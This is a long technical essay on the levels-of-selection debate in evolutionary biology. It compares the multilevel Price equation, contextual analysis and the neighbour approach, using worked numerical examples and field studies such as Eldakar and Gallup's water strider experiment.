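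Much of the theory of altruism, including Hamilton's model and Sober and Wilson's, deals with two types, and Okasha's result holds in those cases. But a population can have more than two types even when the trait being studied is yes-or-no. The moths have two such traits, wing shade and resting habit, which make four types, and their group fitness is not a function of the two trait proportions.

Bourrat's *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* describes two thought experiments that help locate the mistake. In the first, an investigator substitutes one member of a group for another and checks whether the group's character changes in proportion to the difference in trait value. In the second, the investigator removes an individual from its group and checks whether the individual's own character changes. In the optimum example, substitution affects fitness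 non-additively. Raising one member of a pair from 1 to 2 adds 1.5 to the group's mean fitness, raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.5, and raising it from 3 to 4 subtracts 0.5. But removing an individual from its group changes nobody's fitness, so non-additivity under substitution is not evidence that the group matters.

Lloyd explains additivity as linearity. If she means linearity in the trait value, her definition makes the groups in the optimum example a unit of selection. A straight line in Z accounts for all the variance in group fitness, which is 0.0625, but a straight line in z accounts for a variance of only about 0.045 in individual fitness. Some of the additive variance among groups therefore does not appear as additive variance among individuals. Wimsatt's wording correctly excludes the groups as a unit of selection, since each individual's fitness is independent of its context.

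One can extend Okasha's proof to any number of types by giving up the mean trait value and using the proportion of each type instead. If type k makes up a share f_k of a group and has fitness w_k everywhere, then

W = Σ f_k·w_k

which is linear in the proportions, whatever the shape of the fitness function. But requiring each type to have the same fitness everywhere is just requiring that there be no group effect. To check this, an investigator has to find individuals of the same type in different groups. Lloyd accepts that her criterion could not detect group selection in Sober's six populations, where each height occurs in only one group, and suggests rearranging the individuals into mixed groups. Mixing alone is not enough. Both groups in the optimum example are mixed, but no trait value occurs in both, so the formula would fit any offspring numbers at all.

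## How contextual analysis removes the by-product

Comparing individuals with the same trait value in different groups shows whether the group affects fitness, but a population may contain few exact matches. Regression avoids this problem by using all the individuals to estimate how fitness changes with the group mean trait when the individual trait is held fixed. Heisler and Damuth proposed such a regression in 1987 under the name "contextual analysis".

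Contextual analysis comes from the social sciences. Bourrat mentions educational researchers who wanted to know whether pupils' performance depended on their school. A school that admits able pupils will have high average marks even if its teaching adds nothing, so average marks alone cannot show whether the school affects performance.

Heisler and Damuth presented contextual analysis as an extension of a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983 for selection on correlated traits. For example, a regression of fitness on coloration and weight together gives weight a slope of zero if only coloration affects fitness. Heisler and Damuth counted the character of the group as a further trait of each member. A moth then has two traits, its own wing shade and the average wing shade of its group.

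### Fitting the regression

The data are three numbers for each individual: its fitness w, its trait z and its group's mean trait Z. For the four moths in the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, whose offspring numbers equal their trait values, they are:

| Moth | w | z | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

The investigator then fits the equation

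w = a + β1·z + β2·Z + e

where e, the error, is the gap between an individual's actual fitness and the fitness that the rest of the equation predicts. The least-squares method picks the values of a, β1 and β2 that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

β1 is the predicted difference in fitness between two individuals whose own traits differ by one unit and whose groups have the same mean. β2, the contextual coefficient, is the predicted difference between two individuals with the same trait value whose group means differ by one unit. Moths 2 and 3 are such a pair. Both leave two offspring, and the fit gives β2 = 0 and β1 = 1.

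By Heisler and Damuth's criterion, group selection requires a nonzero β2. Okasha explains this in terms of prediction. Learning the average wing shade of a moth's group helps someone predict the moth's fitness only if they don't already know the moth's own wing shade.

The fit requires that group means differ and that individuals differ within at least one group. In Sober's six populations of uniform height, z equals Z for everyone, so the data determine only the sum of β1 and β2. If the moths are grouped as {1, 3} and {2, 2}, Z is the same for all four, so the slope on Z cannot be estimated.

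The regression describes how fitness depends on the two traits, and the Price equation turns it into a statement about evolutionary change. Putting the fitted equation into Cov(w, z) gives

Cov(w, z) = β1·Var(z) + β2·Cov(Z, z) + Cov(e, z)

The constant a has dropped out. The last term is zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with z. And Cov(Z, z) is equal to Var(Z), since the members' deviations from their group's mean cancel out within each group. So

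Cov(w, z) = β1·Var(z) + β2·Var(Z)

In Heisler and Damuth's approach, the first term is the effect of individual selection and the second is the effect of group selection. For the moths, Var(z) is 0.5, so the first term is 0.5 and the second is zero. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives a change of 0.25, all due to individual selection. Under the Price reading, half of the same change was due to the groups.

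This split, like the multilevel Price equation, holds for any data, even when the regression fits badly, so it is not by itself evidence about causes.

### The contextual coefficient as a difference between slopes

To see why β2 is zero for the moths, write an individual's trait as its group's mean plus its own deviation from that mean, z = Z + (z − Z). The fitted equation becomes

w = a + β1·(z − Z) + (β1 + β2)·Z + e

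The deviation z − Z averages zero in every group, so it is uncorrelated with Z. When two predictors are uncorrelated, each has the same slope in a joint regression as it would have alone. The slope on the deviation is therefore

β1 = E[Cov(w, z) within groups] / E[Var(z) within groups]

This is the pooled within-group slope, in which groups with more variation count for more. The slope on Z is the slope between groups:

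β1 + β2 = Cov(W, Z) / Var(Z)

Subtracting one from the other gives

β2 = slope of W on Z between groups − pooled slope of w on z within groups

If fitness is a straight line in the individual trait, w = a + bz, both slopes are b and β2 is zero. This is true for any grouping that allows the fit, and however much of the variance lies between groups. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, draws this case, which he calls hard selection, as a set of parallel lines: the line through the group means is as steep as the lines inside the groups. (If fitness is a curve, the slopes can differ without any group effect, and the method can then give false positives of its own.)

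Now suppose that dark companions also protect a moth, so that each member of the group {2, 3} leaves one more offspring than before. The slope within groups is still 1, but the slope between them rises to 2, and β2 is 1. The covariances, before division by mean fitness, are:

| What affects a moth's fitness | Between-group term | Within-group term | β1·Var(z) | β2·Var(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own wing shade | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
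| Its own and its group's | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In both rows the between-group term exceeds β2·Var(Z) by 0.25. The excess is the by-product, and the slopes give a formula for it:

Cov(W, Z) = (β1 + β2)·Var(Z) = β1·Var(Z) + β2·Var(Z)

Contextual analysis moves β1·Var(Z) from the group part to the individual part. In the altruism example, β1 was −1 and Var(Z) was 0.0625, so this term is the by-product of −0.0625 found earlier.

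### Simple slopes and partial slopes

Okasha expresses both criteria as regression slopes. Since W is the average of w over the group, Cov(W, Z) is also the covariance of individual fitness with Z, so it equals the simple slope of w on Z times Var(Z). Group selection therefore requires a nonzero simple slope on the Price reading and a nonzero partial slope, β2, in contextual analysis.

The simple slope is β1 + β2, so if group means vary, the Price reading and contextual analysis can disagree in only two ways. When β2 is zero and β1 is not, the between-group term consists entirely of the by-product, and there is group selection only on the Price reading. When β1 and β2 are nonzero and cancel, the simple slope is zero, and there is group selection only by contextual analysis. This happens under soft selection, where all groups produce the same number of offspring and their members compete for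 shares. A later section discusses whether this should count as group selection. The two criteria agree when fitness depends on the group mean alone, because β1 is then zero and there is no by-product to remove.

The whole difference comes from the choice of variables. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* points out that a regression on z − Z and Z, instead of z and Z, reproduces the Price split, and that Heisler and Damuth had already discussed circumstances in which this version might suit the causes at work. Using z assumes that a trait value has the same effect on an individual's fitness in any group, whereas using z − Z assumes that the effect depends on how the individual compares with its groupmates. The moths fit the first assumption, because whether a predator overlooks a dark moth does not depend on the shade of the moth beside it.

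Contextual analysis removes the by-product but loses an interpretation that the multilevel Price equation allows. Lehtonen notes that the Price equation's between-group term can be written purely in terms of group fitness, so one can read it as the change that comes from the trait's association with group fitness. Neither part of the contextual split has this meaning on its own.

Okasha also warns that both criteria are at most necessary conditions, since group selection is a causal process and no statistic can guarantee that it is occurring. He compares β2 with Sober's 1984 causal test, which is whether moving an organism to a group with a different character would change its chances of survival and reproduction. If it would, β2 should be nonzero, but a nonzero β2 does not show that the move would make a difference.

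### The neighbour approach

The group mean Z includes the individual's own trait, which has half the weight in a group of two. Bourrat argues that contextual analysis doesn't completely eliminate the by-product, because some of what it attributes to the group is the individual's effect on its own fitness through Z.

The neighbour approach, which Okasha developed from Nunney's work, replaces Z with X, the average trait of the *other* members of the group:

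w = a + β3·z + β4·X + e

Cov(w, z) = β3·Var(z) + β4·Cov(X, z)

If all groups have n members, the coefficients of the two methods are related by

β3 = β1 + β2/n

β4 = β2·(n − 1)/n

So β4 is zero exactly when β2 is, and the two methods always agree on whether there is a group effect. For the original four moths, both attribute the whole change to individual selection. They can disagree widely about amounts, however, as the altruism example shows. There w = 1 − z + 8Z, and the groups have four members, so the neighbour equation is w = 1 + z + 6X. The three splits of the same total, +0.25, are:

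| Method | Individual part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel Price equation | −0.1875 | +0.4375 |
| Contextual analysis | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Neighbour approach | +0.25 | 0 |

The individual part changes sign because the methods hold different things fixed. An altruist leaves one offspring fewer than a non-altruist in a group with the same mean. But if one of the three altruists in group A stopped helping and the others continued, the group mean would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and that individual would leave five offspring instead of six. Helping directly reduces its offspring by one but adds two by raising the group mean, since it makes up a quarter of the group.

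The group part is zero even though β4 is 6. Altruists and non-altruists have, on average, the same share of altruists among their companions (one half), so neither type gains more from its company. In general, Cov(X, z) is r·Var(z), where r is the correlation between groupmates, so the neighbour approach attributes none of the change to groups unless like associates with like. Contextual analysis has no such requirement, because group means vary even when groups form at random. Okasha's *Altruism, group selection and correlated interaction* (2005) cautiously defends one argument that group selection itself requires altruists to associate with one another, though the argument's validity depends on how multilevel selection should be modelled.

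The neighbour approach seems the better choice for this example if the aim is to explain why the behaviour spreads, since each helper is better off for helping. It is also closer to kin selection theory. Lehtonen shows that the regression it uses also underlies a standard form of Hamilton's rule, the condition under which a trait that affects others will spread. In that form, −β3 is the cost to the actor, β4 is the benefit from others, and r is their relatedness. Contextual analysis corresponds to a less common form, in which relatedness to the group includes relatedness to oneself. But the neighbour approach does not suit every case. In Sober's example of the lions and zebras, leaving one animal out of the herd's average speed would misdescribe the cause. Bourrat notes that Okasha allows keeping the individual's contribution in some cases where the group's character is emergent.

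Contextual analysis also has the advantage of not requiring separate groups, because the contextual trait can be an average over neighbours. Goodnight describes a field study of the plant *Impatiens capensis* that he published with Lori Stevens and Susan Kalisz in 1995. The population was continuous, and plants more than 0.25 metres away had little influence on a plant's fitness, so the researchers based the contextual traits on neighbours within that distance. Larger plants produced more open flowers, and neighbours had no detectable effect on this. For the closed, self-pollinating flowers, selection on a plant's own size and selection on its neighbourhood were about equally strong and opposite in sign.

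In *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), Okasha compares all three methods and finds none fully satisfactory. The Price split includes the by-product, and the other two can show group selection when all groups are equally fit.

### Aggression in water striders

Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, chose contextual analysis explicitly to exclude by-products. They studied the water strider *Aquarius remigis*, an insect that lives on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more than their rivals, but they harass females, which can reduce the number of offspring in the whole pool.

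The researchers selected 30 males and 30 females that were actively mating from 136 wild-caught adults, and scored the males for aggression. They set up six pools, each with five males and five females. The males' average aggression was low in three pools and high in the other three, and the researchers matched the females' mating tendencies across pools. For three weeks they recorded matings, eggs, hatching and the survival of young. A pool's fitness was the number of adults it was expected to produce, and a male's fitness was his share of the pool's matings multiplied by the pool's fitness.

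The low-aggression pools had a combined fitness of 102.1, compared with 32.3 for the others. Regressing a male's fitness on his own aggression and his pool's average aggression gave coefficients of 0.393 (p = 0.044) and −0.485 (p = 0.015), respectively. Both are in standard deviations, so among males in equally aggressive pools, one standard deviation more aggression went with 0.393 standard deviations more fitness. Eldakar and Gallup concluded that selection favoured aggression within groups and opposed it between groups.

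A linear by-product could not have created this pattern. Aggression raised a male's fitness relative to his rivals, so the by-product would have made aggressive pools more productive, when in fact they were much less productive. The Price equation would therefore also have indicated group selection against aggression, but weaker. A curved relationship between aggression and fitness is harder to exclude, because fitness across all 30 males peaked at intermediate aggression, and an optimum can produce opposite signs at the two levels without any group effect. The pool records are better evidence than the regression on whether a curve explains the pattern. The two sets of pools produced almost the same number of eggs (1,058 and 1,069), but 80 per cent hatched in the low-aggression pools and 57 per cent in the others.

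The p-values probably overstate the certainty of the result. This kind of regression treats each male as an independent observation, but there were only six values of the pool average among the 30 males, and males in the same pool were affected by the same conditions.

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* raises a different objection to a 2010 study in which Eldakar and other colleagues chose the same method. If males compete for the females in their own patch, aggression helps a male only to the extent that he is more aggressive than his rivals there, so z − Z describes the cause better than z. The objection also applies to the 2011 experiment, where a male's fitness is defined as a share of his pool's output. A male among aggressive rivals would get a smaller share even if his pool produced as many young as any other, so part of the negative coefficient reflects competition within pools,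 and only the rest reflects the lower output of aggressive pools.

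## When contextual analysis gives false positives of its own

For the moths, contextual analysis gave a β2 of zero because fitness was a linear function of wing shade. Without that condition, β2 can differ from zero even when fitness depends only on the individual. The regression controls for an individual's own contribution to fitness only as far as a straight line in one measured trait can capture it. The line misses part of that contribution if fitness is a curve, if the measurements are noisy, or if a second trait also matters. When the missing part is correlated with the group mean, it is counted as an effect of Z, which makes β2 nonzero.

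Heisler and Damuth proposed contextual analysis partly to test whether group membership is needed to explain differences in individual fitness. Researchers who use the wrong regression can conclude that it is needed when it isn't.

### Curved fitness

In the optimum example, w = 10 − (z − 3)² and the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 5}. Weighting the slopes inside the groups, +3 and −2, by the groups' variances gives the pooled slope:

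β1 = (0.25 × 3 − 1 × 2) / 1.25 = −1

The group means are 1.5 and 4, with mean fitnesses of 7.5 and 8, so the slope between groups is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Subtracting the pooled slope leaves

β2 = 0.2 − (−1) = +1.2

None of the four individuals affects another. Yet on the usual interpretation, a unit of the trait reduces its bearer's offspring by one and a unit of the group mean gives every member 1.2 more, which would be altruism.

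Accelerating returns can produce an error in the other direction. With w = z² and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 4}, the within-group slopes are 3 and 6, which pool to 5.4, and the between-group slope is 5. So β2 is −0.4, which would wrongly imply that a high group mean harms the members.

| Fitness and groups | β1 | β2 | Between-group term | β2·Var(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − (z − 3)², {1, 2} and {3, 5} | −1 | +1.2 | +0.3125 | +1.875 |
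| z², {1, 2} and {2, 4} | +5.4 | −0.4 | +2.8125 | −0.225 |

Both entries in the last column should be zero. In the second row, contextual analysis removes most of the by-product, but in the first it attributes six times as much change to group selection as the Price equation does. Contextual analysis corrects the between-group term by subtracting β1·Var(Z), which assumes that the slope within groups also holds between them. Here the two slopes have opposite signs, so the correction makes the error larger.

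More data would not help. In a population with a thousand copies of each group, β2 would still be +1.2, and its p-value would be tiny.

### Why the two slopes differ

When fitness is a curved function of the trait, the pooled within-group slope and the between-group slope average the curve's steepness over different ranges. The pooled slope depends mostly on the curve's steepness where the most variable groups lie. The between-group slope depends on how average fitness changes from one group mean to the next.

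For a quadratic fitness function, w = bz + cz², the error has an exact formula. V is again the variance inside a group. Let S be the average cubed deviation of the group means from their overall mean, and T the average cubed deviation of individuals from their own group's mean. S and T measure skew, and are zero if the values lie symmetrically around their average. Working out both slopes and subtracting gives

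β2 = c · [Cov(V, Z)/Var(Z) − 2·Cov(V, Z)/mean(V) + S/Var(Z) − T/mean(V)]

The linear coefficient b has dropped out, so only the curvature matters. Cov(V, Z) is zero if all groups have equal spread, and the other terms are zero if neither the members nor the group means are skewed. When both conditions hold, contextual analysis gives the right answer despite the curvature. For example, with w = z² and the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the within-group and between-group slopes are both 5.

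The two examples in the table have no skew, because two values always lie symmetrically around their average, so the whole error comes from unequal spread. In the optimum example, Cov(V, Z) is 0.46875 and c is −1, so β2 = −(0.3 − 1.5) = 1.2. Unequal spread is probably common, since traits such as body size often vary more where their average is higher.

If groups form at random, there is no false positive on average, whatever the shape of the curve. The part of fitness that the straight line misses depends only on the individual's own trait, which in random groups is unrelated to its companions' traits. The neighbour coefficient β4 is therefore zero, which makes β2 zero too, although chance can still produce an association in a small sample. Curvature causes false positives mainly where groupmates resemble one another, as in family groups, which is also where the by-product in the Price equation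 is largest.

Resemblance alone does not cause the error. β2 is still zero if the average trait of an individual's companions increases linearly, on average, with its own trait. This happens when group means and individual deviations from them are both normally distributed, and the deviations have the same variance in every group. Curvature also doesn't matter for a trait with only two values.

### Adding a squared term

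The obvious repair is to put the curve into the regression:

w = a + β1·z + γ·z² + β2·Z + e

For w = z² and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 4}, this returns γ = 1 and β2 = 0. The regression has four coefficients and only four individuals, so it fits exactly, and it is easy to see where β2 comes from. Two individuals have the trait value 2, one in each group. Their own traits are the same, so only β2 can account for a difference between their fitnesses. Both leave four offspring, so

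β2 = (4 − 4) / (3 − 1.5) = 0

This result does not depend on the curve being quadratic. If fitness were z³, both individuals would leave eight offspring, and β2 would again be zero.

The squared term also gives β2 = 0 in the optimum example, but for a weaker reason. No trait value occurs in both groups, so the regression can compare individuals across groups only by assuming that fitness is a quadratic function of the trait, which happens to be true here. If fitness is instead z³ in the groups {1, 2} and {3, 5}, the ordinary contextual regression gives β2 = −12. Adding z² changes this to −1.92, but the correct value is 0.

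With more individuals, an investigator could add a cubic term, and then a fourth power, to avoid the false group effect that a straight line can produce. But if the groups don't overlap in their trait values, a sufficiently flexible curve can fit any difference between them, and so can hide a real group effect. The offspring numbers in the optimum example could equally come from a species in which the trait helps its bearers in one kind of group and harms them in another. The investigator can use the data to decide between these two explanations only where the groups overlap.

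### An exact equation for every model of fitness

The contextual split of Cov(w, z) is exact for any data, and van Veelen turns this into a general result, the "Generalized Price equation". Take any regression of fitness that includes a constant and the trait z. Least squares then makes the errors average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with z. Replacing each individual's actual fitness w by the fitness ŵ that the regression predicts therefore leaves the covariance unchanged:

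Cov(w, z) = Cov(ŵ, z)

Writing out ŵ gives a different equation for each regression. If it contains z and z², with coefficients b and c, the equation is

Cov(w, z) = b·Var(z) + c·Cov(z², z)

Each model of fitness has its own version of the Price equation, and the familiar regression form is the version for a straight line. In the optimum example, where b = 6 and c = −1, the quadratic version gives 13.125 − 13.4375 = −0.3125, all of it due to the individual's own trait. Contextual analysis splits the same −0.3125 into −2.1875 for individuals and +1.875 for groups. Both sums are correct, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

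In van Veelen's simulation, a straight line fitted to quadratic data gave a misleading slope of 0.984. When he fitted a quadratic to the same data, the linear coefficient was 0.040 and the quadratic one 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. He also fitted a quadratic to data from a straight line. The unnecessary squared term had a coefficient of only −0.016, and the linear coefficient was 0.999 instead of 1. Omitting a necessary term therefore distorted the estimates far more than including an unnecessary one. But the simulation had 27,500 parents, and in a field study with thirty animals, each extra term makes the other estimates noticeably less certain.

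Fitting a straight line can also miss an effect completely. In van Veelen's example of heterozygote advantage, all individuals without a certain allele die, all those with one copy survive, and half of those with two copies survive. At equilibrium these types make up 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 of the population, and the slope of fitness on the number of copies is exactly zero, even though having one copy rather than none makes the difference between certain death and certain survival.

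Van Veelen extends the result to social traits by adding the trait of the individual's partner to the regression, along with its powers and products. A regression can then be wrong in two ways, by including terms that don't belong and by omitting terms that do. Contextual analysis of a non-social trait with a curved effect on fitness is wrong in both ways, because it includes Z, which has no effect, and omits z², which has one.

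For the optimum example, the neighbour approach gives Hamilton's rule a cost of 0.4, a benefit of 0.6 and a relatedness of 3/7. Relatedness times benefit is about 0.26, which is less than the cost, so the rule correctly predicts that the trait declines, but the cost and the benefit are fictitious. Van Veelen's main complaint about the standard rule is that it always gets the direction of selection right, even where its terms have no biological meaning.

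### Detecting a wrong model

According to van Veelen, a symptom of a wrong model is that its coefficients change with the make-up of the population. The optimum example shows this in a severe form. With the same four individuals, β2 is +1.2 for the groups {1, 2} and {3, 5}, −0.26 for {1, 3} and {2, 5}, and −7.06 for {1, 5} and {2, 3}. When the regression includes z², β2 is zero for all three groupings.

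An investigator who can't rearrange the population can examine the errors. François Rousset argued in 2015 that a regression that omits an interaction is not misspecified, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with its predictors. Van Veelen replies that this is true of every least-squares regression, however wrong. A useful test has to compare the errors with variables that the regression leaves out. In the optimum example, the contextual regression has errors of −2, +2, +1 and −1. They are uncorrelated with z and Z, but their covariance with z² is −2.5, which suggests a curve. But they are also correlated with the product of z and Z, so they would also fit a trait whose effect depends on the group.

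Biologists often predict evolution by combining a trait's effect on fitness with its heritability. David Queller showed in 1992 that this works only under a related condition, which is that the errors of the fitness regression are uncorrelated with breeding value, roughly an individual's genetic disposition towards the trait. In *Queller's separation condition explained and defended*, Birch and Marshall (2014) stress that this condition always refers to a particular regression, because changing the predictors changes the errors. When relatives interact in non-additive ways, the standard regressions of both kin selection and multilevel selection theory violate the condition, and both need additional predictors.

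Their article defends Queller against an earlier critique by van Veelen and colleagues, but the two sides agree that non-additive fitness calls for a richer regression. A regression that meets Queller's condition can still give a false β2. In the examples above, offspring inherit their parents' trait values exactly, so breeding value is z. Any regression that includes z therefore meets the condition, even the one that gives +1.2. The condition ensures that the predicted change is right, but the regression may attribute that change to the wrong level.

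### Objections to the search for a true model

The journal *eLife* published the reviews of van Veelen's paper with his replies. One reviewer pointed out that the covariance form of the equation is no more general than Price's, because Cov(ŵ, z) always equals Cov(w, z). Van Veelen agreed, but kept the name because the regression form does generalize Price's.

The same reviewer objected to the idea of a "true" model behind the data, writing, "Real populations are not governed by mathematical models." On this view, the terms of the Price equation merely describe a given population, and the standards of statistical inference apply only when someone draws a predictive or causal conclusion from them. Van Veelen replied that statistics always involves asking how likely the data would be under one process or another, so it requires the idea of an underlying process.

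Who is right matters little for contextual analysis. A β2 of +1.2 correctly describes the plane that best fits four data points, but calling it a group effect is a claim about what would happen to an individual of the same type in a different group. Even under the reviewer's more relaxed position, that claim needs an appropriate model.

A third reviewer dismissed the paper on the grounds that Hamilton's rule is already exact. Van Veelen accepts that it is, so the objection misses his argument. An otherwise favourable reviewer raised the more serious objection, doubting that field studies could estimate all the additional coefficients. Biologists rarely estimate even the three quantities in the standard rule.

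### Noise in the measured trait

Even if fitness rises linearly with the true trait, measurement error can create an apparent contextual effect. Suppose two moths both have a measured wing shade of 3, one in a group with a mean of 2 and the other in a group with a mean of 4. If half of the measured variation within groups is error, the best estimate of a moth's true shade is halfway between its measured shade and its group's mean, which gives 2.5 for the first moth and 3.5 for the second. The second moth will therefore tend to leave more offspring, although both have the same measured shade and neither is affected by its group.

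Let fitness be w = a + bz, and let the measured trait be z plus an independent random error. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that is true variance. Random error reduces a regression slope in proportion to reliability, so the slope within groups is b times the within-group reliability, and the slope between groups is b times the reliability of the group means. Subtracting one from the other gives

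β2 = b × (reliability of group means − reliability within groups)

In large groups, individual measurement errors nearly cancel in the group mean, so the mean is almost perfectly reliable. If the within-group reliability is one half, β1 and β2 are then each about b/2, and contextual analysis wrongly attributes half of a purely individual effect to the group. This misattribution is smaller in smaller groups. If groupmates have a correlation of one half, β2 is 0.25b in pairs, 0.42b in groups of ten and 0.49b in groups of a hundred.

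As with curvature, random groups don't produce this false positive. Averaging reduces the error in their means, but the true differences between the means are smaller in the same proportion, so group means are as reliable as individual differences within groups, and β2 is zero. Errors shared by a whole group, for example because a different observer scored each colony, cause a different problem. They don't cancel in the mean, and they can make group means less reliable than the individual differences.

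Random errors in the aggression scores cannot explain the negative coefficient of a pool's average aggression in the water strider experiment. Aggression increased a male's fitness relative to his rivals, so such errors should have pushed the coefficient upwards. A more relevant check would be to add a squared aggression term, which allows for a curved relationship between aggression and fitness.

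This problem is well known in educational research, where a compositional effect means that pupils' attainment is associated with their peers' characteristics over and above their own, and a "phantom" effect means that the association is spurious. Perry (2018), in *'Phantom' compositional effects in English school value-added measures*, mentions that pupils at academically selective schools tend to outperform pupils of similar ability at mixed schools. The school or the other pupils might cause such a gap, but a noisy test of earlier ability would also produce one. Perry used data from England's National Pupil Database to simulate the consequences of random error in the baseline scores.

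Televantou, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *Phantom effects in school composition research*, measured how much the correction matters in two real data sets. Among Cypriot pupils in their fourth year of primary school, a school's average achievement had a small, positive and statistically significant effect, which was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for measurement error. Among English primary pupils, the effect was negative before the correction and more negative after it. Both changes are in the direction the formula predicts. Prior achievement helps a pupil, so b is positive and noise makes the contextual coefficient too high.

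Measuring each individual twice gives an estimate of reliability, and dividing each slope by its reliability recovers b in principle, but the reliabilities are themselves uncertain. Pokropek (2015), in *Phantom Effects in Multilevel Compositional Analysis*, compared three methods by simulation: a correction for reliability, repeated draws of plausible true values, and a model that treats the true trait as an unobserved variable at both levels. The last performed best, although all three had limitations.

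### Traits that nobody measured

Suppose that the number of seeds a plant produces is w = xy, where x is its number of flowers and y the number of seeds in each flower. Both are inherited traits of the plant itself, and plants don't affect one another. All plants in one patch have y = 1, and all those in another have y = 3:

| Patch | Flowers x | Seeds per flower y | Seeds w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
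| B | 1, 3 | 3 | 3, 9 |

An investigator who counts only flowers and seeds finds that a plant with one flower produces one seed in patch A and three in patch B. Contextual analysis of x gives β1 = 2.6 and β2 = 6.4. Adding x² reduces β2 to (3 − 1)/(2 − 1.5) = 4 but doesn't eliminate the false positive, because the two plants with one flower differ in fitness.

If the investigator measured y and included the product xy in the regression, β2 would be zero. But this works only because the investigator knows the two traits multiply. If y might also have an effect of its own, the regression needs a separate term for it. Every plant in a patch has the same y, so with two patches the regression can't distinguish this term from one for Z. Telling them apart requires variation in y within patches, or more patches in which y and Z don't vary together.

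A missing trait doesn't always cause a false positive. Suppose that fitness is additive, w = bx + dy, and that the investigator measures only x. Then

β2 = d × (slope of Y on X between groups − pooled slope of y on x within groups)

where X and Y are the group means of the two traits. If y is related to x in the same way at both levels, β1 absorbs all of its effect and β2 is zero. The danger is a difference between the two relationships. For example, each patch might descend from a few founders, some of which happened to have both many flowers and many seeds per flower. The two traits would then go together between patches even if they were unrelated within them.

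Van Veelen also considers cases where fitness depends on genes other than those whose evolution the investigator is tracking. If the regression omits these other genes, the coefficient of the tracked genes includes part of their effect and changes as the association between the two sets changes. Checking the regression's errors against other variables can reveal the omission, but only for recorded genes or traits.

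If the patches differed in soil, a plant moved from poor to rich soil would produce more seeds with the same inherited traits, so its patch would have a group effect in the sense used here. But the effect would come from the soil, not from the other plants. A positive β2 would mean only that plants with more flowers happened to grow in better soil, and adding such plants to a poor patch would not improve the patch.

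Sociologists argued about such cases before biologists adopted the method. In "Context and Consex" (1970), Robert Hauser warned that if groups still differ after controlling for an individual attribute, the differences should not be explained by the group's average of that attribute, because they may have many other causes. The debate continued in Hauser's *Contextual Analysis Revisited* (1974), a reply to an article by George Farkas. In epidemiology, *Bringing context back into epidemiology* lists a correctly specified individual-level model among the requirements for studying how social context affects health.

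### Comparing like individuals across groups

The safest way to deal with an unknown curve is not to fit one. The regression can have a separate constant for each trait value in place of a line or a polynomial:

w = a(z) + β2·Z + e

Here a(z) can be any number for each value of z. The estimate of β2 then comes entirely from comparing individuals that have the same trait value but live in groups with different means. If fitness depends only on z, such individuals have the same expected fitness, so β2 is zero on average whatever the shape of the curve.

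Individuals without a counterpart in another group contribute nothing to the comparison. With w = z² and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 4}, only the two individuals with z = 2 have counterparts, so half the population is uninformative. In the optimum example the comparison is impossible, and reporting that is more accurate than reporting +1.2.

For a continuous trait such as body length, exact matches are rare, so an investigator has to treat similar individuals as identical. This can bring the by-product back. Suppose the four moths in the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, with w = z, are classified so that trait values 2 and 3 both count as "dark". The dark moth in the first group leaves 2 offspring, and those in the second leave 2.5 on average. The group means differ by one, so β2 appears to be 0.5, although its true value is zero. This happens because members of a broad category still differ in their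 traits, and those in groups with a higher mean tend to have higher trait values. Narrower categories reduce the error but leave fewer comparisons. Keeping z in the regression within each category also helps, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

Matching doesn't remove the other two errors. The two moths with a measured wing shade of 3 matched perfectly in the data, but their true shades probably differed. The two plants with one flower matched exactly in x but differed in y. A fair comparison needs individuals alike in every trait that affects their fitness, including unmeasured traits. Cuttings from a single plant, grown in different patches, come much closer to this than plants matched only by flower number.

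## Comparing individuals inside and outside their groups

Growing cuttings of one plant in several patches shows how the same individual does in different groups. Researchers can also remove an individual from its group to see how it does alone. Two partitions of selection compare an individual inside and outside its group instead of using a regression. One compares the individual's fitness, and the other compares its trait.

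The comparison is most useful where contextual analysis fails completely. If the members of each group are identical, as in Sober's six populations, β2 is undefined.

### Counterfactual fitness

Shelton and Michod met this problem in the small volvocine colonies, whose cells they treat as identical. Their solution, which they first set out in *Group Selection and Group Adaptation During a Major Evolutionary Transition* (2014), is counterfactual fitness, written Ω. It is the fitness a cell would have if it kept its own traits but lived in a population of solitary cells. Writing w as (w − Ω) + Ω splits the covariance in two:

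mean(w)·Δmean(z) = Cov(w − Ω, z) + Cov(Ω, z)

The second term is the selection that would act on the cells if they were not in groups, and the first is the selection that the groups add. In a pseudo-group, w equals Ω, so the first term is zero. The smaller the first term is relative to the second, the closer the groups are to being pseudo-groups.

In the model of the algae, the trait is the share of resources that a cell allocates to growth. A solitary cell that allocates more grows faster but is more likely to die, so an intermediate allocation is best. In the version of the model where colonies are pseudo-groups, the whole change is Cov(Ω, z), although the Price partition assigns all of it to groups. In another version, cells in larger colonies die less often, so allocation to growth also has an effect through the colony, and the best allocation differs from that of a solitary cell.

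Some invented numbers illustrate the second version. Half the colonies consist of cells with an allocation of 0.5, and the other half of cells with an allocation of 0.6:

| Allocation z | Offspring alone Ω | Offspring in the colony w | w − Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The covariance between fitness and the trait, Cov(w, z), is +0.025. It is the sum of the group's contribution, +0.05, and the −0.025 that selection on solitary cells would contribute. The Price partition gives a between-group term of +0.025 and a within-group term of zero, so it does not show that these two contributions have opposite signs.

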